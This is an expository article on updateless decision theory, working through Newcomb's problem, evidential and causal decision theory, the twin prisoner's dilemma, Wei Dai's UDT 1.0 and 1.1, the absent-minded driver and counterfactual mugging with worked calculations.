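# Updateless decision theory and the problem of self-knowledge in Newcomb-like problems

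## Newcomb's problem and the two standard decision theories

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A decision theory is a method for ranking the options of an agent, which may be a person or a program, given its beliefs and values. Under most decision theories, the agent picks the act that is best given everything it has observed. A UDT agent instead follows the complete plan of behaviour that looked best before it made those observations. Dai designed the theory for Newcomb-like problems, in which the state of the world depends on what the agent would decide, and not only on the physical effects of its act. The agent therefore has to reason about its own decision, which creates a difficulty that nobody has fully settled. An agent that ranks acts by their consequences can go wrong because it knows too much about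 which act it will choose.

Newcomb's problem came from William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend in 1963, at a cocktail party according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

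| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious and that people split about evenly over what it is. He sorted the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers for a 1974 column by Gardner, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the writers, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and most of the rest thought the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers lean towards taking both. The encyclopaedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

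### Two ways to weigh an outcome

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The two standard theories disagree about which probabilities to use. Let A be an act, let S₁, S₂ and so on be the possible states of the world, exactly one of which obtains, and let u be the utility of an outcome. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each state conditional on the act:

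V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × u(A and Sᵢ), where P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A).

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the state would obtain if the agent were to perform the act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* writes with the sign ">":

U(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × u(A and Sᵢ).

V measures how welcome the news of the act would be, and U measures how much good the act would do. For most decisions the two agree, because acts are usually evidence for exactly what they cause.

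In Newcomb's problem they come apart. Suppose the predictor is right with probability q whichever choice the agent makes, and utility is proportional to money. For EDT the sums are:

V(one box) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q

V(both) = q × 1,000 + (1 − q) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q

One-boxing is worth more when 2,000,000q is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when q exceeds 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works through the case of a 75% predictor, where one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

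CDT starts from the fact that the prediction is already made. Nothing the agent does now can cause the box to be full, so the probability that it would be full is the same number p for either act:

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing has the higher expected payoff by exactly $1,000, whatever p is. An agent who is 99% sure that the box is empty expects $10,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, and one who is 99% sure that it is full expects $990,000 and $991,000.

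A causal reasoner can end up one-boxing if the predictor may work by simulating the agent, because the agent then cannot be certain that it is not the simulation. Cooper and colleagues consider an agent that gives each possibility a probability of one half. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, and if it is the original, one-boxing costs $1,000, so one-boxing comes out $499,500 better on average. This approach changes the agent's beliefs about where it is but keeps CDT's decision rule. It works for many Newcomb-like problems, but Cooper and colleagues also describe some where the prediction changes abruptly as the agent's behaviour shifts and no reasonable set of such beliefs rescues CDT.

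### The dominance argument and the smoking lesion

The case for two-boxing does not depend on probabilities. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in every state, so it dominates one-boxing. Nozick illustrated the argument by imagining that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that someone stares into it for a week before the agent chooses. If this observer wishes the agent well, they must hope that it takes both boxes, whatever they see inside.

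One-boxers reply that dominance reasoning is reliable only when the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. In Newcomb's problem, too, the probabilities of the states depend strongly on the act, so an agent that takes both boxes almost never gets $1,001,000.

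Nozick had considered this rule and rejected it because of a case in which the dependence exists but should plainly be ignored. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball on the ground that choosing scholarship would be a sign of the gene. The choice is evidence about who his father is but does not affect who his father is.

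The best-known version of this objection to EDT is the smoking lesion. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan gives it as the sort of example on which the case against EDT rests. Susan enjoys smoking and knows that smokers get lung cancer more often. But smoking is harmless in this example, and a genetic lesion causes both the cancer and the taste for cigarettes. CDT implies that she should smoke, while EDT, applied naively, implies that she should abstain because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

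Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, does the algebra for a variant with a parasite that, by assumption, makes people ill and also fond of cats. (Everyone knows that real cigarettes cause cancer, which muddies intuitions about the original.) Let s be the small pleasure of adoring cats and B the large cost of the illness. EDT then recommends adoring cats only if

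s / B > P(ill | adores cats) − P(ill | does not).

If the illness is a hundred times as bad as the pleasure is good, EDT recommends giving up cats whenever the probability of illness is more than one percentage point higher for those who adore them. CDT treats the choice as an outside intervention, which cuts the causal link from parasite to choice. The probability of illness is then the same whichever option the agent chooses, so CDT recommends adoring cats, which has the higher expected utility by s. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices her own craving already has the evidence of illness that her choice would give her, so she learns nothing more by acting on it. This reply is known as the tickle defence.

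This is a weaker argument against one-boxing than it first appears. Nozick himself warned that a clear case does not settle an unclear one unless someone explains why the difference in clarity does not affect the answer. The lesion is present or absent regardless of how Susan would reason about cigarettes, whereas a good predictor would have made a different forecast if the agent had been disposed to decide otherwise. Cooper and colleagues call every problem on which CDT and EDT disagree "Newcomblike", including the smoking lesion. In the narrower sense, the state has to depend on what the agent would decide, so the smoking lesion does not qualify. One can consistently smoke in the lesion problem and take one box in Newcomb's problem, where UDT also takes one box.

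### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The argument for one-boxing is that it foreseeably leads to better results. One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" because one-boxers get millions while two-boxers get thousands.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied on behalf of two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million, because it was already missing when they chose. "The riches were reserved for the irrational," he wrote. William Bamberger, an economist, had earlier objected in *Scientific American* that one-boxers compare the average takings of people who choose one box with those of people who choose two, when they should compare what a given individual would get from each choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that CDT is compatible with the view that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor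 makes its forecast. Under CDT, the act of one-boxing is still a mistake.

Lewis did not think that this reply should move a one-boxer. He had hoped for a moral that favored neither side, that a good enough predictor can reward any kind of irrationality, and he tested it by imagining a predictor who rewards whatever EDT calls irrational. No such predictor is possible. Suppose EDT calls one-boxing irrational. The predictor then fills the box for those it expects to one-box, which makes one-boxing excellent news, so EDT recommends it after all. The same reasoning applies, with the options swapped, if EDT calls two-boxing irrational. If EDT is indifferent, the predictor never pays out, and two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so EDT is not indifferent. By the one-boxer's own standard, then, an irrational choice can be richly rewarded only by surprise, and nobody is surprised in Newcomb's problem.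 Lewis concluded that the argument ends in a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (2018) defends the same verdict. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) has a two-boxer propose measuring a chooser's rationality by the wealth it creates over the long run rather than the wealth it ends up with.

The two sides disagree about how to judge a decision theory. Lewis's answer will satisfy someone who wants to evaluate a single act once the boxes are on the table, but someone deciding what kind of agent to be, or to build, has good reason to judge a theory by how much money its followers end up with.

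### A Newcomb-like problem without a predictor

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) showed that Newcomb's problem does not require a magical being. The forecast need not come before the choice, provided the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a forecast, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could have served as one. The obvious process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of its situation and see what the replica does. The most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice.

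So let there be two prisoners in separate rooms. Each may take $1,000 or decline it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines. That is a prisoner's dilemma. Taking the thousand is better for each whatever the other does, yet both do better if both decline. It is also Newcomb's problem twice over, with each prisoner as the other's predictor. Lewis derived a general threshold for the disagreement between the theories. If r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, EDT declines the thousand when the estimated reliability of the "prediction" exceeds (1 + r)/2. Here r is 0.001, which gives 0.5005 again, so a fairly poor replica will do. (Lewis averages the reliability over the two possible choices, which need not be equally predictable.)

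The twin prisoner's dilemma is the extreme case, in which the prisoners think exactly alike and know it. EDT recommends cooperating, because each prisoner can expect the other to make the same choice. CDT recommends defecting, because neither prisoner's choice can affect the other's. Two CDT agents therefore get $1,000 each, while two cooperators would get $1,000,000 each. Lewis accepted that result and recommended defecting however alike the prisoners are. Many one-boxers find this case more persuasive than Newcomb's problem. If the prisoners run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, it is impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects, yet the argument for defecting relies on comparisons with those outcomes.

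### Priors, policies and the agents in question

An agent's prior is its set of probabilities before the observations in question. When the agent observes E, updating replaces the prior probability of a hypothesis H with P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E). Someone who gives a die one chance in six of showing a six, and then learns that the number is even, updates to one in three. The formula is undefined when P(E) is zero, and EDT has the same problem because it divides by the probability of the agent's own act. In 1981 Lewis briefly discussed the case of an agent already certain that it will take both boxes, which has no defined conditional probability for what happens if it takes one. He held that such an agent has stopped deliberating.

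A policy assigns an action to each possible observation. A person who will hear a forecast of rain or sun, and can take an umbrella or leave it, has two actions but four policies, including "take it if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it" and "take it regardless". One can rate policies by the prior, asking which one the agent would have wanted to commit to before it was in the situation. Newcomb's problem has only one possible observation, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act. The best policy by this test is to one-box, if the prediction is treated as depending on the policy. The difference between rating policies and rating acts is greater when different observations call for different actions.

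A "consequentialist agent" here is one that picks an action by comparing what would follow from each available one; the term does not imply any ethical theory. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, describe a chooser who does this by considering statements of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen". CDT and EDT agents are both consequentialist in this sense, but they interpret the "if" differently. A consequentialist agent is well-behaved if its procedure always returns a choice, and returns the best one wherever the link between action and outcome is plain. In a choice between one dollar and a hundred dollars with no predictor involved, an agent that never decides fails the first condition, and one that takes the single dollar fails the second.

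Some agents in the UDT literature are programs that choose by proving theorems about themselves, so understanding them requires some logic. A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting sentences, and rules for deriving further sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is always consistent, but a consistent system may still prove falsehoods. In these systems, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Arithmetic relies on this convention. "If n is divisible by four, then n is even" should hold for every whole number, including 3, where both halves are false, and 6, where only the first half is. For an agent that in fact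 takes only the opaque box, "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets a billion dollars" and "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets nothing" are therefore both true. The "if" in CDT usually has a stricter meaning. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, the conditional is true if Q holds in the nearest possible world where P holds. But if P holds in no possible world, this conditional is automatically true as well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

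## How an updateless agent computes its choice

A consequentialist agent must work out what would follow from each of its options. CDT traces the physical effects of an act, and EDT considers what the act would be evidence for. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, traced how a program's output affects every other program that depends on it. He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S. S receives an input X, a string of bits containing all the agent's memories and sensory data, and returns an output string Y, which is the decision. S can read its own source code, but it cannot find the answer by running that code, because the question is what the code ought to do.

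### What follows from an output

Suppose that S, given X, returns Y instead of Z. The most immediate consequence, a mathematical one, is that every program that calls S with the input X receives Y. An agent that knows how such a program works can work out how receiving Y instead of Z changes the rest of the program's run. Other programs depend on S less directly. One might contain a subroutine with quite different code that always returns the same output as S, or always returns just the first bit of it. Dai counted the behaviour of these programs among the "logical consequences" of the choice, even though they never call S.

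Most people care about the physical world and have no preferences about programs. Dai therefore regarded the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent finds every place in this program where S receives input X, and chooses the output that makes the whole run go best. Dai acknowledged that nobody knew how to translate preferences about the world faithfully into preferences about a program.

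An agent is usually unsure which universe it lives in, so the procedure uses a list of world-programs:

1. The designers give S a list of world-programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and a utility function U. This function assigns a number to each combination of runs E = ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩, where E₁ is a complete history of P₁, E₂ a complete history of P₂, and so on.
2. S receives the input X.
3. For each possible output Y, S estimates how probable each combination of runs would be if S(X) were Y.
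4. S uses these probabilities to work out the expected utility of each Y, and returns the Y with the highest.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal restatement, writes M(X, Y, E) for the probability in step 3. S then maximises

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all combinations of runs E.

If the agent's preferences about one possible universe do not depend on what happens in the others, U is a weighted sum with one weight for each world-program. The weights serve as a prior, and observations never change them. Dai proposed a default list of world-programs that covers every mathematical structure, because nobody can rule out the cosmologist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all mathematical structures physically exist.

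Nearly all the difficulty lies in M, which Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine". It has to deal with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that already have a definite answer. The billionth digit of pi is such a fact for most people, and so is the output of a long program that nobody has run yet. Dai did not explain how the subroutine would work. He assumed "for now" that the agent had one, because nobody knew how to reason under this kind of uncertainty. He also described the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as a temporary placeholder. McAllister's version requires only that the probabilities be non-negative and add up to one for each X and Y. A designer can therefore make a UDT agent choose anything by picking M to suit, so any claim about what UDT recommends rests on an argument about how a sensible M would behave. (Later writers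 replaced M with a search for formal proofs.)

### Newcomb's problem as a program

Dai's own first example was counterfactual mugging, a problem about a coin toss, but Newcomb's problem shows the method more simply. One can write it as a program that calls the agent twice:

```
def newcomb():
    if S("two boxes") == "take one":
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    if S("two boxes") == "take one":
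        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

The first call represents the predictor, which makes its forecast by running the agent's program. The second represents the agent's choice. If S returns "take one", the first call fills the opaque box and the second takes only that box, for $1,000,000. If S returns "take both", the first call leaves the opaque box empty and the second collects $1,000. S therefore returns "take one".

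The other two outcomes in the dominance argument, $1,001,000 and nothing, cannot occur here, because S is deterministic and receives the same input both times.

To model a fallible predictor, one can add a line that reverses the forecast with probability 1 − q. The expected payoffs are then the same as for EDT, so UDT takes one box whenever q exceeds 0.5005. A predictor might also study the agent's code without running it. The agent then has to examine the predictor and judge how much the forecast depends on what S returns, which is again a task for M.

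A two-boxer may object that this formulation decides the answer in advance. If we replace the first call with a constant, on the grounds that the money is already in the box or it isn't, S will take both boxes. One-boxers reply that a constant misdescribes the problem, since by hypothesis the forecast tracks the agent's program. This reply is convincing when the predictor runs an exact copy of S. It is weaker when the predictor's code agrees with S on most but not all inputs, because Dai gave no general test for when one computation depends on another.

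### Learning from an urn

Dai used an urn example to show that an agent that never updates can still learn from experience. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability q that the ball will be red. The agent scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white. The score is never above zero, and confident mistakes lower it the most.

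The world-program goes through the ten draws and calls S before each of them, with the colours so far as the input. The balls can come out in 10! orders, about 3.6 million, and the agent gives them all equal weight. Take the input "red", which S receives before the second draw in half of the orders. Its answer to this input makes no difference to the score in the other half, so S can ignore those orders when it compares answers. In the orders that remain, the next ball is red four times out of nine, and the average score for the draw is

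(4/9) log₂ q + (5/9) log₂(1 − q).

This is highest at q = 4/9, the same answer a Bayesian would reach by updating on the first ball. The same reasoning applies at every later draw, so S always returns the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. It does this without ever setting the probability of an order to zero and rescaling the rest.

In the sample run Dai printed, the first three predictions are 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375, and the final score is about −7.98. This strategy gets the same score whatever order the colours come in, because the probabilities it gives the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252, one divided by the number of possible colour sequences. An agent that ignored its input and answered 0.5 every time would score −10. A UDT agent therefore uses its observations to find out which part of its plan applies.

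### The fault in the first version

Dai added that S could approximate the right predictions by brute force, generating random functions from histories to predictions, working out the average score of each and keeping the best. This method compares complete policies, whereas the 2009 procedure looks for the best output for the one input that has arrived. Dai returned to this difference in February 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. He had assumed that an agent which optimised each output separately would end up with the best policy, because it takes account of the logical connections between its instances, but he had now found an apparent counterexample. The problem doesn't show up in the urn example, because the total score there is a sum with a separate term for each draw, so the answer to one input never changes which answer to another is best.

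*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates the fault with a game. An agent presses either a red button or a green one. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second choice, and has it choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

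Demski and colleagues write the original theory, now UDT 1.0, as

π\*(o) = argmaxₐ E(u | π\*(o) = a).

Here o is the current observation, π\* is the agent's actual policy, u is utility, and E is the expected value under the prior. "Argmax" gives the action a that makes the expression after it largest. The condition specifies only how the agent responds to o, so the agent has to rely on what it already believes about itself to predict how it responds to every other observation.

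Suppose the agent believes that its other instance presses red with probability r, whatever this instance does. Pressing red is then worth 5r dollars on average, and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r). Red is better when 5r > 10(1 − r), or r > 2/3. An agent that starts out expecting to press red can therefore press red both times, confirming its expectation, and get $5 instead of the $10 it would have gotten by pressing green both times.

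The threshold of 2/3 holds only if the agent treats the two choices as independent. If it is certain that both instances will press the same colour, green is worth $10 and red $5, so UDT 1.0 presses green. In general, it presses red only if the other instance is more than twice as likely to match a red choice as a green one. Demski and colleagues point out that UDT 1.0 would also press green every time if the experimenter did not say which turn it was, because both instances would then have the same observation and therefore the same output.

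Dai's counterexample suggests that even a good M may not always avoid the trap by recognising how closely the instances resemble each other. The agent has two copies, one of which sees the number 1 and the other the number 2, and each must answer A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. If M treats the copies as certain to answer alike, both options look worthless. The copies would succeed if M led copy 1 to expect B from the other and copy 2 to expect A, but UDT 1.0 does not supply these expectations. A designer who builds them into M has solved the problem for the agent, and could just as easily have built in expectations that make the copies fail.

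*UDT1.01*, a 2024 post that opens a series on making the theory computable, describes the problem using game theory. The players are the same agent in different situations, and they all want the same thing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Pressing red twice is an equilibrium of the button game because if only one instance switched to green, the payoff would fall from $5 to nothing. Players with identical goals can still be stuck in a poor equilibrium if each takes the others' behaviour as given.

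### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, has the agent compare complete policies:

π\* = argmax over π of E(u | π\* = π).

In McAllister's version, M takes a whole mapping f from inputs to outputs, and M(f, E) is the probability of the runs E if the agent were to implement f. The agent finds the best mapping before it considers its input. It then looks up its input in that mapping and returns the corresponding output.

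In the button game, pressing green on both turns earns $10, pressing red on both turns earns $5, and the two mixed policies earn nothing. UDT 1.1 presses green however strongly it expected to press red, because each condition "π\* = π" specifies its behaviour on both turns, so the agent doesn't have to guess what it will do. In the game with numbered copies, "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are equally good. Both copies run the same program, so they will choose the same policy as long as the program has a definite rule for breaking ties.

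The repair works only when the players are instances of a single agent. If two agents with different programs played the button game together, each could still expect the other to press red and would then do best by pressing red too.

Both formulas define π\* in terms of itself. Demski and colleagues note that a program can avoid this apparent circularity with a quine, a standard way for code to refer to its own text. They also explain that π\* inside the expectation is the agent's own name for its policy, so the agent reads the condition "π\*(o) = a" as "I do a". This is a substantive supposition if the agent does not yet know what it will do, but it is either trivial or contradictory if the agent already knows its policy in detail.

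UDT 1.1 coordinates better than UDT 1.0 but requires more computation. *UDT1.01* considers an agent that acts for n steps and receives one of |O| possible observations at each. It could find itself in roughly |O|ⁿ histories, and a policy assigns one of |A| actions to each history, so there are about |A| raised to the power |O|ⁿ policies. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, there are 1,023 histories in which the agent may have to act and 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. UDT 1.0 would compare only two actions in whichever history it found itself, although calculating the expected utility of each could still be hard.

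No search method avoids this much computation in every case. For any policy, one can describe an environment that rewards the agent only if it follows exactly that policy in all conceivable circumstances, and the agent can find that policy only by trying policies one by one. The agent's prior would also have to fully describe how the environment responds to every policy, which is far more information than any real agent starts with. *UDT1.01* concludes that progress depends on considering a narrower class of environments with more structure. Demski and colleagues also find it unrealistic for an agent to settle everything in one calculation at the start, since real agents have to do some new thinking when a situation arises. They therefore consider UDT 1.0 the more promising version to develop, despite its fault.

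### The absent-minded driver

In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a problem in which an agent may face the same choice twice without knowing it. A driver's route home has two exits that look alike. The first leads to a dangerous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. He is absent-minded, and at an exit he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

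The corresponding world-program calls S once at the first exit and, if S continues, calls it again at the second with the same input. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. He can do better by leaving the matter to chance. Let S return a probability c of continuing. The driver gets home with probability c(1 − c) and reaches the motel with probability c², so the expected payoff is

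4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

The expected payoff is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. UDT 1.0 finds this answer because a single output determines what the agent does at both exits, so the agent never has to estimate which exit it has reached.

A driver who does estimate it can talk himself out of the plan. Suppose he intends to continue with probability 2/3. He is certain to face the first exit and has a probability of 2/3 of facing the second, so when he sees an exit he thinks it is the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. He now reconsiders what c should be for the rest of the journey. If he is at the first exit, c is worth 4c − 3c², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − c) + c = 4 − 3c. His expected payoff is

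(3/5)(4c − 3c²) + (2/5)(4 − 3c) = (8 + 6c − 9c²)/5,

which is highest at c = 1/3. A driver who followed this advice at every exit would average only 1, compared with 4/3 under the original plan.

Updating alone does not cause this problem. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in 1997 that at any exit the driver controls only what he does there, and should treat his behaviour at the other exit as given. Continuing from the first exit is then worth (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2, and continuing from the second is worth 1. On average, continuing is worth (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5. Exiting is also worth (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 8/5, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. The mistake was to combine the estimate of where he is with the assumption that he is deciding for both exits. This repair only shows that the best plan is stable once he has it, whereas UDT finds the plan directly.

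The fault in UDT 1.0 returns if S must return a definite action and a display in the car shows a random digit, 1, 2 or 3, at each exit. The driver can now achieve c = 2/3 by exiting on one digit and continuing on the other two, but the three digits are different inputs. Suppose a UDT 1.0 driver sees a 1 and expects that he would continue on a 2 or a 3. If he also continues on a 1, he will always end up at the motel, which is worth 1. If he exits on a 1, the average payoff is 4/3, so he exits. But if he reasons the same way about the other digits, he exits on every digit and gets 0. UDT 1.1 compares all eight policies. Continuing on none, one, two or three digits is worth 0, 1, 4/3 and 1 respectively, so it selects a policy with exactly one exit digit and follows it at both exits.

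### Evidence, causation and logic

All these calculations start from the supposition that S(X) is Y, or that the agent's policy is π, and determine what would happen. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares treating this supposition as evidence, as a physical cause and as a logical premise.

A causal graph represents each variable in a problem as a node, with arrows from causes to effects. Conditioning on a variable means learning its value and revising one's beliefs about everything connected with it. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Setting the agent's decision D to d is written do(D = d). A mechanised graph adds a node for the mechanism behind each variable, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism behind D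 is the agent's decision rule, R. In Newcomb's problem, both the decision and the predictor's forecast depend on R.

With U for utility and Obs for what the agent has observed, the quantities to maximise are:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]
- Functional decision theory: E[U | do(R = r)]

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, recommends that an agent make the choice it would want every instance of its decision function to make. When an EDT agent conditions on taking one box, it learns something about its own rule (R), and therefore about the forecast and the money. A CDT agent intervenes on its decision (D), which cuts the arrow from R to D. The decision then gives no evidence about the forecast, so the agent takes both boxes. An FDT agent intervenes on R, which changes both the forecast and the decision, so it takes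 one box.

In this framework, a CDT agent that selected a rule instead of an act would also take one box in Newcomb's problem, because the graph makes the forecast an effect of the rule. The twin prisoner's dilemma, in which CDT defects, therefore separates causation from logical dependence in a way that Newcomb's problem does not. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a UDT agent as reasoning that the same algorithm determines both actions. The agent therefore compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperates.

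In the graph, the twins' common source code produces a decision rule on each twin's machine. A physical intervention changes the rule on only one machine, so the other twin behaves as before. A logical intervention changes what the source code produces wherever it runs, so it affects both twins. By the same reasoning, a CDT agent that selects a rule would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor had used an old copy of the source code, because changing the agent's own machine could not affect that copy.

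MacDermott and colleagues combine the three readings with the choice between updating and not updating. This gives six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updating FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
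| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it expects that the agent would take only that box if it saw the million there. This condition avoids a contradiction. If the predictor had to forecast what the agent will actually do, an agent could take one box when the million is missing and both when it is there, and every forecast would be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let predictions depend on the agent's rule but not on its actual decision.

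Sources disagree about which row UDT belongs in. Demski and colleagues' formulas use ordinary conditional expectations, which would make it updateless EDT. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopaedia entry on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published the theory, also describes it as evidential in style. The entry quotes Soares, who recalls that Dai does not endorse FDT's use of causal graphs and is holding out for an approach based on "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution". MacDermott and colleagues accept that Dai intended an evidential theory but prefer to class UDT with FDT, because both seem meant to capture the same kind of dependence. One of their reasons is that UDT appears to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion. A policy of smoking may be evidence of the lesion, but whether someone has a lesion does not follow logically from what S returns.

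Timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, has a similar motivation. It also treats the agent as choosing the output of an abstract computation, but it takes a more causal approach and, unlike UDT, still updates on observations. Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with independently discovering that a decision theory should vary the logical output of the agent's algorithm. UDT combines this idea with the selection of whole policies. FDT is also updateless, but MacDermott and colleagues note that Yudkowsky and Soares had the agent choose only its output for the current observation. Their version resembles UDT 1.0 in that respect, while the formula above is closer to UDT 1.1 because it selects a complete rule.

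The three readings also differ in how an agent could learn what it needs to know. To apply EDT, an agent only needs to watch similar agents in the same situation and record what they choose and what they get. CDT requires a randomised trial in which an outsider assigns the acts in a way that no predictor could have foreseen. For logical dependence, MacDermott and colleagues cannot say even in principle what experiment would help, because nobody can observe what would happen if a given function had a different output from the one it has. A conditional like this, whose starting point is impossible, is called a "counterpossible". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection to FDT. He observes that Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly say the agent must reason from counterpossibles but do not explain how to compute probabilities under them. Soares and Fallenstein had already conceded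 that no fully satisfactory formal account existed.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only conditional probabilities, and it seems to give different verdicts only in cases that philosophers doubt are well-defined, such as the smoking lesion. But these probabilities are conditional on the agent's own behaviour, and according to LessWrong's entry, a UDT agent does not know in advance what it will do, since it runs the calculation to find out. It does know something about itself, as a person knows that she is unlikely to walk into a wall. The more it knows of this kind, the fewer policies it thinks it might follow, though it still has to compare the others.

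## Why the agent does not update on what it observes

A UDT agent keeps the same weights on its world-programs whatever it sees. In the urn example this made no difference to its answers. In other problems, an agent that updates does worse by the standard of its own prior. The best known is counterfactual mugging.

### Counterfactual mugging

The problem comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, the usual name in this literature for an honest and extremely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On one result, Omega asks the agent for $100. On the other, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid when asked. Nesov made tails the losing side. Dai's program in *Towards a New Decision Theory* has Omega ask on heads, and the agent starts with $100. If Omega always predicts correctly, the agent finishes with these amounts:

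| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. If a policy of paying increases the probability of Omega predicting payment by d, the agent gains $10,000d on average when the coin lands tails and loses $100 when it lands heads. Paying is therefore the better policy if d exceeds 0.01.

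Suppose the coin has landed heads and Omega asks for the money. A CDT agent has updated on heads, so it gives tails a probability of zero. Paying would leave it with nothing and refusing would leave it with $100, so it refuses. An EDT agent also refuses. Its willingness to pay would be strong evidence that Omega rewards it on tails, but it has already ruled out tails. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* also lists CDT and EDT as refusing, and lists UDT as paying.

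The value of a policy π shows where the theories part:

EU(π) = ½ × u(heads, π(heads)) + ½ × u(tails, π(heads)).

In most problems, the payoff on tails depends only on π(tails), the agent's response to tails. The agent can then choose each response separately, and dropping the tails term after seeing heads does no harm. Here the response to heads appears in both terms, so an agent that drops the tails term no longer maximises the sum.

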